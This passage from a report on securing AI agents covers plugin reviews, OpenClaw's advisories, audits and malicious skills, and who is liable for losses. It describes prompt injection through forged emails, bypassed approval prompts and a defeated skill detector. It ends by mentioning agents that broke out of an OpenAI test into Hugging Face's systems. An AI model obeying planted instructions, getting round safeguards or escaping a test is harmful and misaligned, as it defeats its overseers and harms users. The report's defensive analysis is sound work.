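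AI agents searched the code for weaknesses, another agent tried to confirm them with harmless attacks, and two of the researchers reviewed the remaining findings. The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications, and rated about two-thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities high or critical. One healthcare platform exposed a large amount of customer information. The sample was not limited to agents or to independent developers, so 91% is not a failure rate for either. The results are still a useful check on what developers say in interviews, because the researchers examined the software itself.

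Experience also affects how people check such software. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders and found that non-coders, novices and professionals viewed the code's quality similarly but checked it in different ways. It concludes that vibe coding lets more people create software "without equally distributing the expertise to evaluate it". *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 sources from outside academic publishing, found that people often skipped testing, trusted the code uncritically or left the checking to AI. The Chinese developers' habits therefore don't seem unusual, although none of this work shows how common they are among people who build agents.

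### What model suppliers check

Model suppliers once had more control over what developers released. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in October 2022 the company stopped making developers wait for its approval. The following month, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and began monitoring for violations instead.

Model suppliers still set rules for independent developers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits some uses for everyone, sets requirements for high-risk uses and gives guidelines for agents. Consumer products that use Claude for legal, financial or employment purposes need human oversight and must disclose that they use AI, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*. A bill-paying agent might well count as a financial use. But the developer has to read and apply the policy, and 21 of the 28 developers rarely read such documents.

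OpenAI enforces its rules with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, user reports and human review, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. This monitoring can catch someone who uses a model to write scam emails. It is much less likely to reveal that an honest developer forgot to set a spending limit or encrypt a database, because the model may never receive information about those parts of the agent.

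### What agent stores and app stores inspect

OpenAI began accepting apps for review in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It now lists them as plugins, which can contain written instructions, connections to outside tools, or both. The tools run on the developer's server and connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software.

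OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes how developers submit plugins. A developer verifies their identity and uploads the plugin, and software scans its instructions and tools. If the plugin uses outside tools, the developer also supplies a video, a test account if users have to sign in, five tasks the plugin should complete and three requests it should decline. After publication, OpenAI scans the tools daily and holds back changes that fail its automated checks.

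The rules in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* cover several faults a small developer might miss. A plugin needs a privacy policy and may collect only the data its task requires. Each tool must have accurate labels showing whether it changes anything, whether its effects could be irreversible and whether it reaches the open internet. Tools should also be safe to retry where possible, or carry a warning that a retry may repeat an action, such as paying a bill. The full bill-paying agent would almost certainly still fail the review, because OpenAI does not allow plugins to transfer money or collect payment-card data.

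Eight test cases are enough to show that a plugin basically works, but they can easily miss rare faults. A plugin that failed at random on one task in 20 would still have about a 66% chance (0.95^8) of passing all eight. The developer also writes the cases and can run them before submitting the plugin. OpenAI says its app safety work includes red-teaming, but it does not promise to test every plugin this way.

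According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company stores the tools' descriptions but not the server's code. After approval, a developer can therefore change the code without another review, as long as the server keeps to the approved description. This lets developers fix faults immediately, but they can also introduce new ones that no reviewer has seen.

OpenAI applied its rules loosely in its earlier store for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found several "girlfriend" chatbots in the store, although the company banned GPTs for romantic companionship. OpenAI also required GPTs that used outside services to link to a privacy policy, but did not check what the policy said. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found accessible policies for 92 of 109 service domains, and one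 GPT still had a placeholder address. OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, and its written rules for reviewing plugins look considerably stricter.

Apple and Google also review phone apps before listing them in their stores, and both require a privacy policy. But an app may be little more than a chat window for an agent on the developer's server, and the developer can give that agent new tools after the review.

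### What a shared link avoids

A developer can add a tool to ChatGPT without listing it in the directory. According to OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin*, someone can paste in a server's address, read a risk warning and tick a box that says "I understand and want to continue". OpenAI's reviewers do not examine the server first. OpenAI has called developer mode, an earlier way to add such servers, "powerful but dangerous" and warned that a malicious server might try to steal information (*ChatGPT Developer mode*).

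OpenAI still restricts unreviewed tools. According to *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, only business and education customers can use unreviewed tools that can make changes, while individual Pro subscribers can use such tools only to read data. ChatGPT may also ask for confirmation or block an especially risky action. OpenAI's developer terms cover these private connections too, so the company can object if it discovers a violation, though a ban would not help anyone already harmed.

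Plugins with lifecycle hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work) cannot enter the directory. OpenAI tells developers who need hooks to have users install the plugin manually. This keeps a risky feature out of the directory, but users who want it must install software the directory's reviewers have not checked.

Developers can avoid the stores by releasing an agent on their own website or sharing it as a file in a chat group, as many of the Chinese developers did.

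| Outside check | What it inspects | If the developer shares the agent directly |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier's monitoring | Use of the model, for policy violations | Still applies, unless the agent runs on a local model |
| OpenAI's plugin directory | Identity, privacy policy, tool labels and test cases | The user sees a warning instead |
| Phone app store | The app and its privacy policy | A website or direct download avoids it |
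| Building platform's scan | Security weaknesses in the code | Can still run before release |

The scan in the last row is probably the easiest check to extend to developers who share links, because it runs while they are building. A separate paper also called *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reports that Lovable offers a scan that finds security problems and can fix them automatically. The researchers ran a different scanner on seven small, early-stage products and found weaknesses in several. A code scan could find an exposed database, but it would probably not detect that an agent follows instructions in a forged email.

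Zhang and colleagues propose that platforms provide ready-made attack tests, including a mock email service with hidden malicious instructions. The developer of a bill-paying agent could see whether it would send money to a fake criminal before any user connected a real account. A platform could run this test automatically before it created a public link, which would take the developer almost no time. The 13 interviewees who built their own software or connected directly to a model would still have to find such a test and choose to run it.

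## How open-source agent projects test and secure their releases

An open-source project publishes its code and usually its tests, so outsiders can check what they would have to take on trust from an independent developer. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 such projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. Most had tests of whether the software worked, but only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks.

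### What the repositories contain

The researchers searched GitHub for phrases such as "AI agent" and "browser agent", and added projects from curated lists. When they repeated the searches on 21 May 2026, they got 5,852 hits, including duplicates. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars (public bookmarks from GitHub users), connected to a language model, contained something a person could run or install, and let the model take actions such as editing a file. Of the final 157 projects, 72 were programming agents, 31 were personal assistants, and 19 controlled a browser or a whole computer.

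Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded how the agent could act, which safeguards limited it, what the developers tested and where harm might occur. They had to cite a specific file for every entry. Language models helped find relevant files, and people checked the results. The researchers did not calculate how often reviewers agreed, so another team might get somewhat different counts.

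| Kind of test | Projects out of 157 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87%) | OpenHands tests whether it cleans up old sandboxes |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (61%) | Browser Use tests whether its agent can reach a prohibited website |
| Evaluations, benchmarks and red-team-like tests | 78 (50%) | Gemini CLI tests whether its agent picks the expected tools |
| Prompt-injection and other adversarial tests | 8 (5%) | hermes-agent tests its scheduled tools and bundled skills |

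A project can appear in several rows. Conventional tests are probably the most common because they are cheap. A test of whether a tool reads "£84.20" correctly gives the same result every time and needs no model. Testing whether a forged email can hijack an agent requires calling a model repeatedly, and a volunteer may have to pay for each call.

Even the count of eight may be too high. One of the eight projects, oh-my-claudecode, tests that its scaffold puts fixed instructions ahead of other text and rejects suspicious file paths. These are useful checks of the code, but they don't show whether the model would obey a hostile message. Browser Use tests that its agent can't bypass a list of blocked websites and that the software strips out password fields, but the researchers found no tests of whether a hostile page could take over the agent.

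Readers can learn little about volunteers in particular from these figures, because the sample includes Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Companies can run tests that never appear in a public repository. OpenAI publishes a system card for Codex, for example, so it clearly does more than its repository shows. The study also can't show that a safeguard works, because the reviewers counted a sandbox if they found one in the code, whether or not it would contain a real attack.

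### Safeguards that cover only some routes

An agent can often do the same thing in several ways, and Dai and colleagues' central finding is that a safeguard on one route may be missing from another. Suppose the bill-paying agent has a payment tool that asks for approval. The agent can also type the saved card's number into a checkout page, send the same details with a command, or run on a schedule at night when nobody is there to approve. If the approval prompt is part of the payment tool, an attacker can avoid it with a forged email that steers the agent to another route.

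The researchers found overlapping routes in 152 of the 157 projects. Of these, 142 had some form of approval or authorisation, but only 106 had a sandbox and 101 had rules on which actions were allowed. In 123 of the 157 projects, an action that the agent checks in ordinary use might also be possible in another mode, such as an automatic mode.

Many projects also lacked the most direct safeguard against a risk they carried. Agents in 153 projects might read or write files outside their workspace, and 46 of those projects had no visible sandbox. Agents in 155 projects might leak passwords or keys, and 56 of those projects had no visible way to manage or hide them. In hexstrike-ai, a request that needed no login could trigger commands on the host computer, and the researchers found no sandbox to contain them.

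These are potential weaknesses, and the researchers did not try to exploit them. But Trail of Bits, the firm that audited Comet, reports that it bypassed approval prompts in three agent platforms and ran its own commands.

Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each safeguard to the thing it protects rather than to one interface. For the bill-paying agent, a spending limit set by the card's issuer would apply no matter how the agent tried to pay. They also recommend a test that fails whenever someone removes a safeguard. A volunteer could do both cheaply, since neither necessarily requires a language model.

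### OpenClaw's first three months

OpenClaw is much better documented, partly because so many people examined it in public. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read email, shop, edit files and run commands. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it acts without waiting for each request.

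OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, got sudden attention in late January 2026 after a Hacker News post described in *Agents Unleashed*. It collected more than 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). There was no pilot group, and Steinberger could not have recalled the copies people had downloaded.

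CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* says the software's early design assumed that it would run in a trusted local environment. That was reasonable for one developer's experiment on his own Mac, but a poor assumption for strangers who might put the agent on a rented server to reach it from anywhere. The security vendor Penligent notes that the project's documentation recommended accepting connections only from the same computer and warned against exposing the control page to the internet.

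Many people exposed OpenClaw to the public internet anyway. In mid-February, Fort, who works for a company that sells security software, repeated a count from someone else's scan in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*. The scan found more than 42,000 exposed installations, 93% of them (about 39,000) vulnerable. Scans like this look for computers that respond to the public internet the way OpenClaw would. They can include abandoned trials and researchers' decoys, and they miss installations behind a firewall, so the figure doesn't show how many people used OpenClaw or how many were harmed. Fort also reports that the project changed its default access settings in January, but people who had already installed OpenClaw might still have had the old ones.

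The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let attackers take over an installation if a user clicked a link. The malicious web page could steal the token that controls the installation, then take it over within milliseconds. Blocking incoming connections did not stop the attack, because the user's own browser made the connection. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, in late January, and the public learned of it on 3 February. The university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

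Better instructions would have helped only some users. Shea-Blymyer, an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), acknowledged that OpenClaw had security pages and was trying to keep people alert, but thought most average users were unlikely to understand the problems fully. Safe default settings don't require users to understand them.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

People extend OpenClaw with skills, which are add-ons made of written instructions and sometimes code. They share these on a marketplace called ClawHub. A malicious skill can install malware on the user's computer or instruct the agent to do something harmful. For example, a skill advertised as a way to organise household bills could instruct the agent to send a copy of each bill to a stranger.

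Attackers were using ClawHub early in 2026, in a campaign SecurityWeek calls ClawHavoc. By mid-February, OpenClaw had arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to check skills. But on 25 June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that steal information from Macs.

A scanner can miss malicious skills and flag harmless ones. Trail of Bits found that it could defeat ClawHub's detector for malicious skills, and honest authors complained that the detector had flagged their work. In a post on OpenClaw's blog in spring 2026, Steinberger wrote that the team had closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month, and that about 460 were appeals over false alarms. A count of malicious skills therefore depends heavily on whether someone counted every flagged skill or examined each one. The number of skills also changes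 as people upload them and moderators remove them, so counts made a month apart could differ widely.

OpenClaw has since added more checks. According to its list of blog posts, every skill now has a card explaining what it does and where it came from, and an NVIDIA tool scans each skill for hidden instructions. Tencent's security software also scans skills. Different scanners may catch different attacks, but users still have to decide whether to trust a skill that has passed every scan.

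### Advisories in place of a pre-release review

OpenClaw found most of its known flaws after launch, whereas a large company would try to find them beforehand. The project published these flaws as security advisories, which are notices that describe a flaw and usually identify the affected versions and the fix.

| Period | Advisories | Who reported the count |
|---|---|---|
| Up to mid-February 2026 | 73 published | Fort |
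| November 2025 to March 2026 | More than 280 | CertiK |
| 10 January to 30 April 2026 | 535 published, out of 1,309 filed | OpenClaw |

More people were looking for flaws, and many of them used AI tools that can produce a plausible report in minutes, so the sevenfold increase between February and April does not mean that the software got seven times worse. The project received an average of about 12 reports a day. Steinberger wrote that handling an advisory used to mean stopping everything to reproduce, fix and disclose the flaw, which might work five times a year, but "fifteen times a day breaks the process."

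The maintainers closed 746 of the 1,309 reports (57%) as invalid. Reports that claimed a critical flaw were the least reliable, with 95 of 109 rejected. Some reports described only an agent's ability to run commands, which is an intended feature.

The maintainers judge reports against a policy they wrote. It assumes that each agent serves one trusted person, so people who share an agent also share its access to tools. The policy is a sensible way to filter out weak reports, but it also leads the maintainers to classify as "invalid" some reports of behaviour that could hurt a family or office sharing an agent without having read the policy.

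The policy does not treat the model itself as trustworthy. A May 2026 advisory in the OSV (2026) database describes a flaw in the guard meant to stop the model from changing its own saved settings. Only the owner could reach the faulty function, but the maintainers rated the flaw as high severity because a misled model could use the function on the owner's behalf. The repaired version rejects any settings change by the model that isn't specifically allowed. Outsiders can read the maintainers' reasoning as well as the fix, and few of the companies in the AI Agent Index offer anything similar for their agents.

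Advisories cannot fully replace review before release, though, because people are already running the software when someone finds the flaw. OpenClaw published almost five advisories a day between January and April. A user who waited a week to update could have been running a version with dozens of publicly described flaws, and attackers could read the descriptions too. Many of those flaws would not have affected a person using the agent alone. Steinberger says most of the repairs address threats that arise when several people use one agent.

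### From one developer to a foundation

OpenAI hired Steinberger on 15 February 2026. According to *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (Mijares Torres, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" that OpenAI would keep supporting. Steinberger wrote in his announcement on steipete.me that keeping the project open source had always mattered to him.

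By summer, the foundation was an American non-profit. OpenClaw's announcement lists its first full-time employees, six in engineering and four in operations. Volunteers still do much of the work, and most of them have day jobs. Tencent has added full-time maintainers for security and ClawHub, and Red Hat has a team that includes a core maintainer. Because the foundation is a legal entity, EU law might treat it as an open-source steward, which has lighter duties.

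Steinberger used to release each version alone. By the time of his spring post, he shared the job with a foundation employee, and each release had to pass scripted checks and get a sign-off. Tests of the whole agent, which someone previously had to run on a laptop, also began to run on every proposed code change. These are basic precautions for software that can read people's mail and run commands, and the project adopted them months after the software had become popular.

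OpenAI employs Steinberger, who still makes the project's technical decisions. It also donates to the foundation and supplies AI models and a security tool. The foundation says OpenAI has committed to keeping the project independent, and the foundation's largest donor is the University of Michigan. The open licence also offers some protection, because anyone unhappy with the project's direction can continue from a copy of the code. Hiding a flaw would be hard because everyone can read the code, but OpenAI could more easily influence which problems the maintainers work on first.

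The new staff had many proposed changes to review. Maintainers told GitHub that some contributors had hundreds open at once, produced by automated systems. Steinberger calls these proposals "prompt requests". Other people copied someone else's proposal to build up a record of accepted work, because the maintainers had used badges showing that record to judge whom to trust. The project now looks for screenshots, test results and transcripts of the contributor's conversation with an AI agent. Maintainers also use AI to help review AI-written code. This is probably unavoidable at this volume, but it is unclear how much of the code a person reads.

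### The Trail of Bits audit

The most thorough outside review came through Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI launched with Trail of Bits in June 2026. AI models search open-source code for flaws, and security engineers check the findings before passing them on, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). This check matters because a maintainer may already get a dozen doubtful reports a day. In the programme's first week, the teams found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 fixes across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

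OpenClaw published a recap of its own audit in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that recap, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. OpenClaw fixed all that needed action, in version 2026.8.1 and in an older version it maintains for users who want fewer changes.

Several causes came up repeatedly:

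- Permissions did not always carry over correctly when an agent handled a request in several steps.
- The software sometimes had more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule written for one name could miss another.
- The software could check one resource or action and then use a different one.
- An agent in the middle of a long task could keep access that its owner had since withdrawn.

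If a user approves a bill-paying agent's payment to the electricity company and the account number then changes, the third fault might let the agent pay the new number without asking again. The fourth might let a scheduled payment go through after the user has disconnected the card. Dai and colleagues had identified risky routes without confirming that anyone could exploit them. The audit confirmed faults of a similar kind in one widely used agent.

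The auditors reported no critical flaws, which is encouraging, but the number they found depends on how long they looked and at which parts. The listed causes also concern permissions in the code, not how often a forged email would hijack the agent.

OpenClaw's users had the software for months before anyone audited it this thoroughly, but they could read about the results roughly three weeks after the release that contained the fixes. The audit of Perplexity's Comet took place before launch but stayed unpublished for about ten months. Perplexity's approach protected early users better, at least from the flaws the auditors found, while OpenClaw's gave users more information for deciding whether to keep using the agent.

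### Version 2.0 and its sandbox

ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw 2.0 Update Enhances Security Controls Amid Scrutiny* (2026) dates version 2.0 to 30 August. Version 2.0 is the same release as 2026.8.1, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), so it included the audit's fixes. The release also improved how the agent stores secrets such as passwords and isolates risky work.

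Before version 2.0, OpenClaw had released 106 versions in 230 days, about one every two days. Fixes reached users quickly at that pace, but so did mistakes. The project wrote about two troubled April releases in a blog post titled "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week". The team then went nearly seven weeks without a release while it worked on version 2.0. OpenClaw's post on the new version says the team took the extra time to make sure the update worked for new and existing users.

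The release combined more than 16,000 code changes from 933 contributors, 569 of them first-time contributors, and made up about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. If most of them arrived during those seven weeks, the maintainers were accepting more than 300 a day. Even a paid team can't review that many carefully, so the project depends heavily on automated tests and AI reviewers. The slower channel suits people who mainly want security fixes, because they could get the audit's repairs without taking 16,000 other changes.

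TechSpot reports that OpenClaw 2.0 still has its sandbox off by default. Without it, a hijacked agent can reach anything that its user's account and the remaining safeguards allow. The maintainers have a practical reason to be cautious about restrictions, because people complained when they tightened the limits on which files an agent could use. Someone who installs an assistant to tidy a folder of receipts may switch off every safeguard if it can't open the folder.

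Steinberger argues that OpenClaw serves one trusted person, and that groups should give each person a separate agent and turn on sandboxing. This handles untrusted colleagues well but email less well, because even an agent with a single owner reads messages from strangers. For an agent that can read a mailbox and run commands, sandboxing would be more useful on by default, with a simple way to grant access to chosen folders.

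The default also affects how to judge outside tests. In February, 20 researchers published *Agents of Chaos*, reporting serious failures in six OpenClaw agents they had attacked for two weeks. Steinberger objects that they disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as if they came from the normal product. His objection about the guardrails is fair, and the paper has since acknowledged that they were disabled. His objection about the sandbox is much weaker, since a user who accepts the default settings doesn't have one either.

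### Whether public code gets better scrutiny

Steinberger argues that openness is why OpenClaw "got safer quickly, in public". Outsiders found many of its flaws. Fort's company alone found those behind 15 of the 73 advisories published by mid-February. *OpenClaw Security Evolution*, a personal blog post from mid-February on jcmunera.pages.dev, reports that one critic, Jamieson O'Reilly, became a security adviser to the project. The post describes the state of the software about two weeks earlier as "genuinely bad", but reports that the project had since fixed more than 40 flaws. Another outsider published a free tool that runs 55 checks on an installation. If the product had been closed, these people could have reported faults but could not have read the code or written the repairs.

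Anyone could examine OpenClaw's code once it was published in November, but most of the scrutiny came after the software was popular enough to be worth a researcher's time. The project had 200,000 stars by mid-February, when Fort was still saying that few people had audited its code. It later published a security plan on its trust site that included an open threat model, a manual review of the entire codebase and a formal process for handling reports, all of which would have been useful before people connected their mailboxes.

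That also makes OpenClaw unrepresentative of open-source projects. Steinberger calls it the most-watched AI agent project in the world, and that attention brought it paid maintainers, free security tools and an audit. A project with 100 stars, the minimum in Dai and colleagues' sample, can't expect any of this. Its code is just as public, but the person who wrote it may be the only one who has read it, and a low number of advisories may mean only that no one has looked for vulnerabilities.

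Reading an agent's code can also reveal a missing login check, but it can't show how the model will respond to a cleverly worded email. Polyakov, the outside tool's developer, told SecurityWeek that the tool makes prompt injection harder but doesn't solve the problem.

Steinberger could hardly have paid for a professional audit of a weekend project, or reasonably have been expected to foresee its popularity. Public review was a fair substitute, even if it came late. It was less necessary for the simplest protections, because one developer can require a password for every connection and leave the command tool off by default before the first download.

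## Who is answerable when an agent does harm, and what users can recover

Suppose a user asks an agent to go through their email and pay whatever is due. Attached to one message is a letter, apparently from the user's savings bank, that contains a hidden instruction. An add-on converts the letter to text and passes it to the agent, which follows the instruction and sends £8,000 of the user's savings to a fraudster. The fraudster owes the money back but has probably disappeared, so the user needs to recover it from someone else.

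The possible defendants depend on where the agent came from.

| Role | Large company's hosted agent | Independent developer's agent | Free open-source agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The company | A supplier the developer pays | A supplier the user pays directly |
| Agent builder | The company | The developer | Volunteers, perhaps with a foundation |
| Deployer | A budgeting service that offers the agent to its customers | The developer | The user |
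| Add-on author | A business in the company's directory | The author of a free code package | An anonymous member of a marketplace |
| Payment provider | The user's bank | The user's bank | The user's bank |

### The bank

A user is better off claiming against the bank first, because that claim does not require proof that anyone built the agent badly. The bank can also afford to pay.

If a customer did not consent to a payment, a British bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Under a separate rule, in force since October 2024, banks must reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricks into making a domestic transfer of up to £85,000, minus an excess of up to £100.

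Neither rule clearly covers the transfer in the example. The customer allowed the agent to make payments, so the bank could argue that the customer consented to the transfer. It could also argue that the second rule does not apply because the fraudster deceived software, not the customer. It would be odd for a customer to lose both protections this way, and an ombudsman might well side with the customer, but the rules were written before agents were common and do not mention them.

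American law has a similar gap. It limits a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account, and it is unclear how this exception applies to a hijacked agent.

The main evidence is the bank's record of how it verified the payment and the agent's log of why it paid. How the user connected the agent also matters, because a bank could more easily allege gross negligence against someone who typed a banking password into a downloaded agent than against someone who used a bank-approved connection.

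### Negligence and the value of a review

If the bank refuses, the user can try to show that a developer was negligent. That means proving that the developer owed the user a duty of care and caused the loss by failing to take reasonable care.

When a user loses only money, the duty of care is a serious obstacle to a negligence claim. English and American courts are reluctant to award damages for such losses unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility for the claimant's finances. A budgeting service that offers to manage customers' bills may have done so, but volunteers who publish code for anyone to download almost certainly have not.

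Some American courts decide what care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by its size (*L*). A defendant who omitted the precaution was careless if *B* < *P* × *L*. Suppose it costs £3,000 to make the agent ask before it pays anyone new, and without this step one user in 5,000 loses £8,000 each year. With 10,000 users, the expected loss is £16,000 a year, so a careful developer would add the step. With 100 users, it is £160. A small developer could therefore defend leaving out an expensive safeguard, but not a cheap one, such as limiting the agent to payees the user has already saved.

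To hold a developer liable for skipping a review, the user has to show both that the developer skipped it and that a reasonable review would probably have found the fault. If the agent obeys 3% of forged letters, a test with 300 of them would almost certainly have revealed the problem. If it obeys one in 10,000, the same test would have had only about a 3% chance of revealing it, and the developer could argue that skipping the test made no difference.

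A documented review can help either side in a lawsuit. Records of thorough tests and timely fixes are good evidence of care, especially if the developer followed official guidance on agents, which courts can consider even when it is voluntary. But a record that lists "pays a forged bill" as a known risk, with no fix, proves that the developer foresaw the danger. Skipping the review to avoid creating such a record would be a mistake, because prompt injection is so widely known that a court could find it foreseeable without any internal record.

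Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

Agency law leads to a similar result, because software is not a legal person and cannot owe anyone money. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same principle can hurt users, because if the agent is the user's tool, the bank can treat the agent's payment as the user's own.

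### Product liability and stolen money

Under product liability, the user must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, and has no exemption for small businesses.

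Under the directive, a court can order a developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the user shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The developer cannot escape liability through its terms of service. The maker of a defective component, which could include a model supplier, can also be liable.

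But the directive probably wouldn't help this user. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. According to its preamble, purely financial loss is not grounds for a claim. Someone whose agent deletes the family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but someone whose agent gives away £8,000 probably could not claim the money back. National law may still allow other claims, but in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases.

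The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a paid product, the company, rather than the developers, is liable for defects in that software. Software supplied in exchange for users' personal data can count as commercial even if it is free of charge.

The directive does not apply in Britain. In the United States, courts have disagreed on whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for purely financial loss.

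### A large company's hosted agent

The user has a contract with the company or the budgeting service, probably both. A contract claim can cover money losses, so it avoids the main weakness of the negligence claim. In Britain, a business that provides a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and cannot exclude that duty in its terms. The user would have to prove that the company breached this duty, for example by letting the agent pay a stranger without asking.

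Good evidence probably exists, but the company holds most of it. Its logs should record what the agent read and did, and its test records should include how often similar attacks succeeded. European and British users can ask for their own personal data, which may include the log, and the company normally has a month to respond. They can't get the test records this way and would usually need a court order for them.

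The company's terms of service are likely to limit what the user can recover. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such terms, reports that Anthropic limits damages to the greater of $100 or the user's payments over the previous 12 months. Under that limit, someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, about 2% of the stolen savings. ConductAtlas has found similar clauses on 19 platforms.

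Anthropic also warns users that an agent's actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended", in a passage quoted by ConductAtlas. ConductAtlas says users are responsible for the consequences of those actions, but that the law on this is not settled. Courts in the EU and Britain can refuse to enforce unfair consumer terms. A $240 limit on a service with access to someone's savings looks vulnerable on those grounds, but the user would have to go to court to challenge it.

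A large company could easily pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. The user's own costs are a bigger problem. In England, a claim for £8,000 is under the £10,000 small-claims limit, so the user would not need a lawyer, but a user who hired one usually could not recover the fees, even after winning. An expert who could explain why the agent obeyed the letter might charge more than the claim is worth.

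A claim against the budgeting service may be easier. The service offered the agent under its own name and chose the settings, so it would struggle to blame the model if it had switched off approval for new payees. However, it might not be able to pay a thousand customers at once. The claim against the add-on's author is weak. The add-on converted a letter to text, as advertised, and the user would have to show that a careful author would have removed hidden text or marked it as untrusted.

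### An independent developer's agent

A claim against an independent developer is often easier to prove but harder to collect on. Suppose a student sold the agent through a chat group, gave it unlimited access to payments and never tested it with a forged letter. The user could show that the student had not taken even an easy precaution. The student's messages would also be evidence, particularly if the student had promised in them that the agent was safe. Formal records may not exist, since many of the Chinese developers interviewed by Zhang and colleagues kept little data.

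A student without a limited company is personally liable for the whole amount but may have nothing to pay it with. If the user has a 60% chance of winning and a 20% chance of then collecting the full £8,000, the claim is worth

0.6 × 0.2 × £8,000 = £960

before court fees and the user's time. A developer who trades through a limited company may be no easier to collect from, because the company can close with an empty bank account.

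The model supplier has the money to compensate the user, but the user has no contract with the supplier. The supplier can argue that the student chose the agent's permissions, and that it had published test results showing that some attacks succeed. If the student pays the user and then tries to recover the money from the supplier, the supplier's terms are likely to prevent that. ConductAtlas quotes Anthropic's terms for developers, which exclude liability for "indirect, incidental, punitive, consequential, or exemplary damages".

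The user is unlikely to recover money from the free code package's author, because the student chose to use the package and its licence almost certainly disclaims liability. The user therefore has to rely more on their bank to recover the money than in the hosted version.

### A free open-source agent

Here the user is also the deployer. They downloaded the agent, connected the bank account and chose the settings, so much of a claim against anyone else would depend on what the user did.

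Open-source licences commonly provide the software "as is". The MIT licence, one of the most widely used, offers it "without warranty of any kind" and excludes the authors' liability for any claim or damages. But some countries do not let such a clause cover deliberate harm or gross negligence, and Britain does not let a business exclude liability for a death its negligence causes. A user suing over lost savings, though, would first have to show that unpaid volunteers owed them a duty of care, and would probably fail.

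That seems fair for most volunteers. Fewer people would publish free code if it could cost them their house, and they can't control how strangers use it. It is less clearly fair for a foundation with paid staff and corporate donors that promotes an agent to people who are not programmers. Such a foundation might be able to pay a few claims, but its money comes from donations and it can rely on the same licence.

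The user is likely to have plenty of evidence, because the code and its history are public and the log may still be on the user's own computer. Security advisories may prove that the maintainers knew of the fault. But they can also weaken the user's claim, because someone who ignored a published fix for a month is partly to blame for the loss.

The author of a malicious add-on would clearly be liable but may be impossible to identify. The user could try to recover losses from the marketplace that distributed the add-on, especially if its operator had received warnings and left it up. The user pays the model maker directly and so has a contract with it, but the model maker can point out that someone else wrote the payment tool and that the user left the sandbox off.

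### Insurance

Liability insurance could make a small developer worth suing, but some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability policies. General liability policies mostly cover injury and physical damage anyway, so a developer sued over lost savings would need professional or cyber cover and would have to check it for AI exclusions.

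A few specialist firms, such as Armilla, sell insurance against AI failures, mainly to businesses. A student selling an agent for a few pounds is unlikely to buy it.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Two lawsuits in California are testing who is responsible when an agent does harm that nobody told it to do. Both concern the agents that broke out of an OpenAI cybersecurity test in July 2026 and entered Hugging Face's systems.

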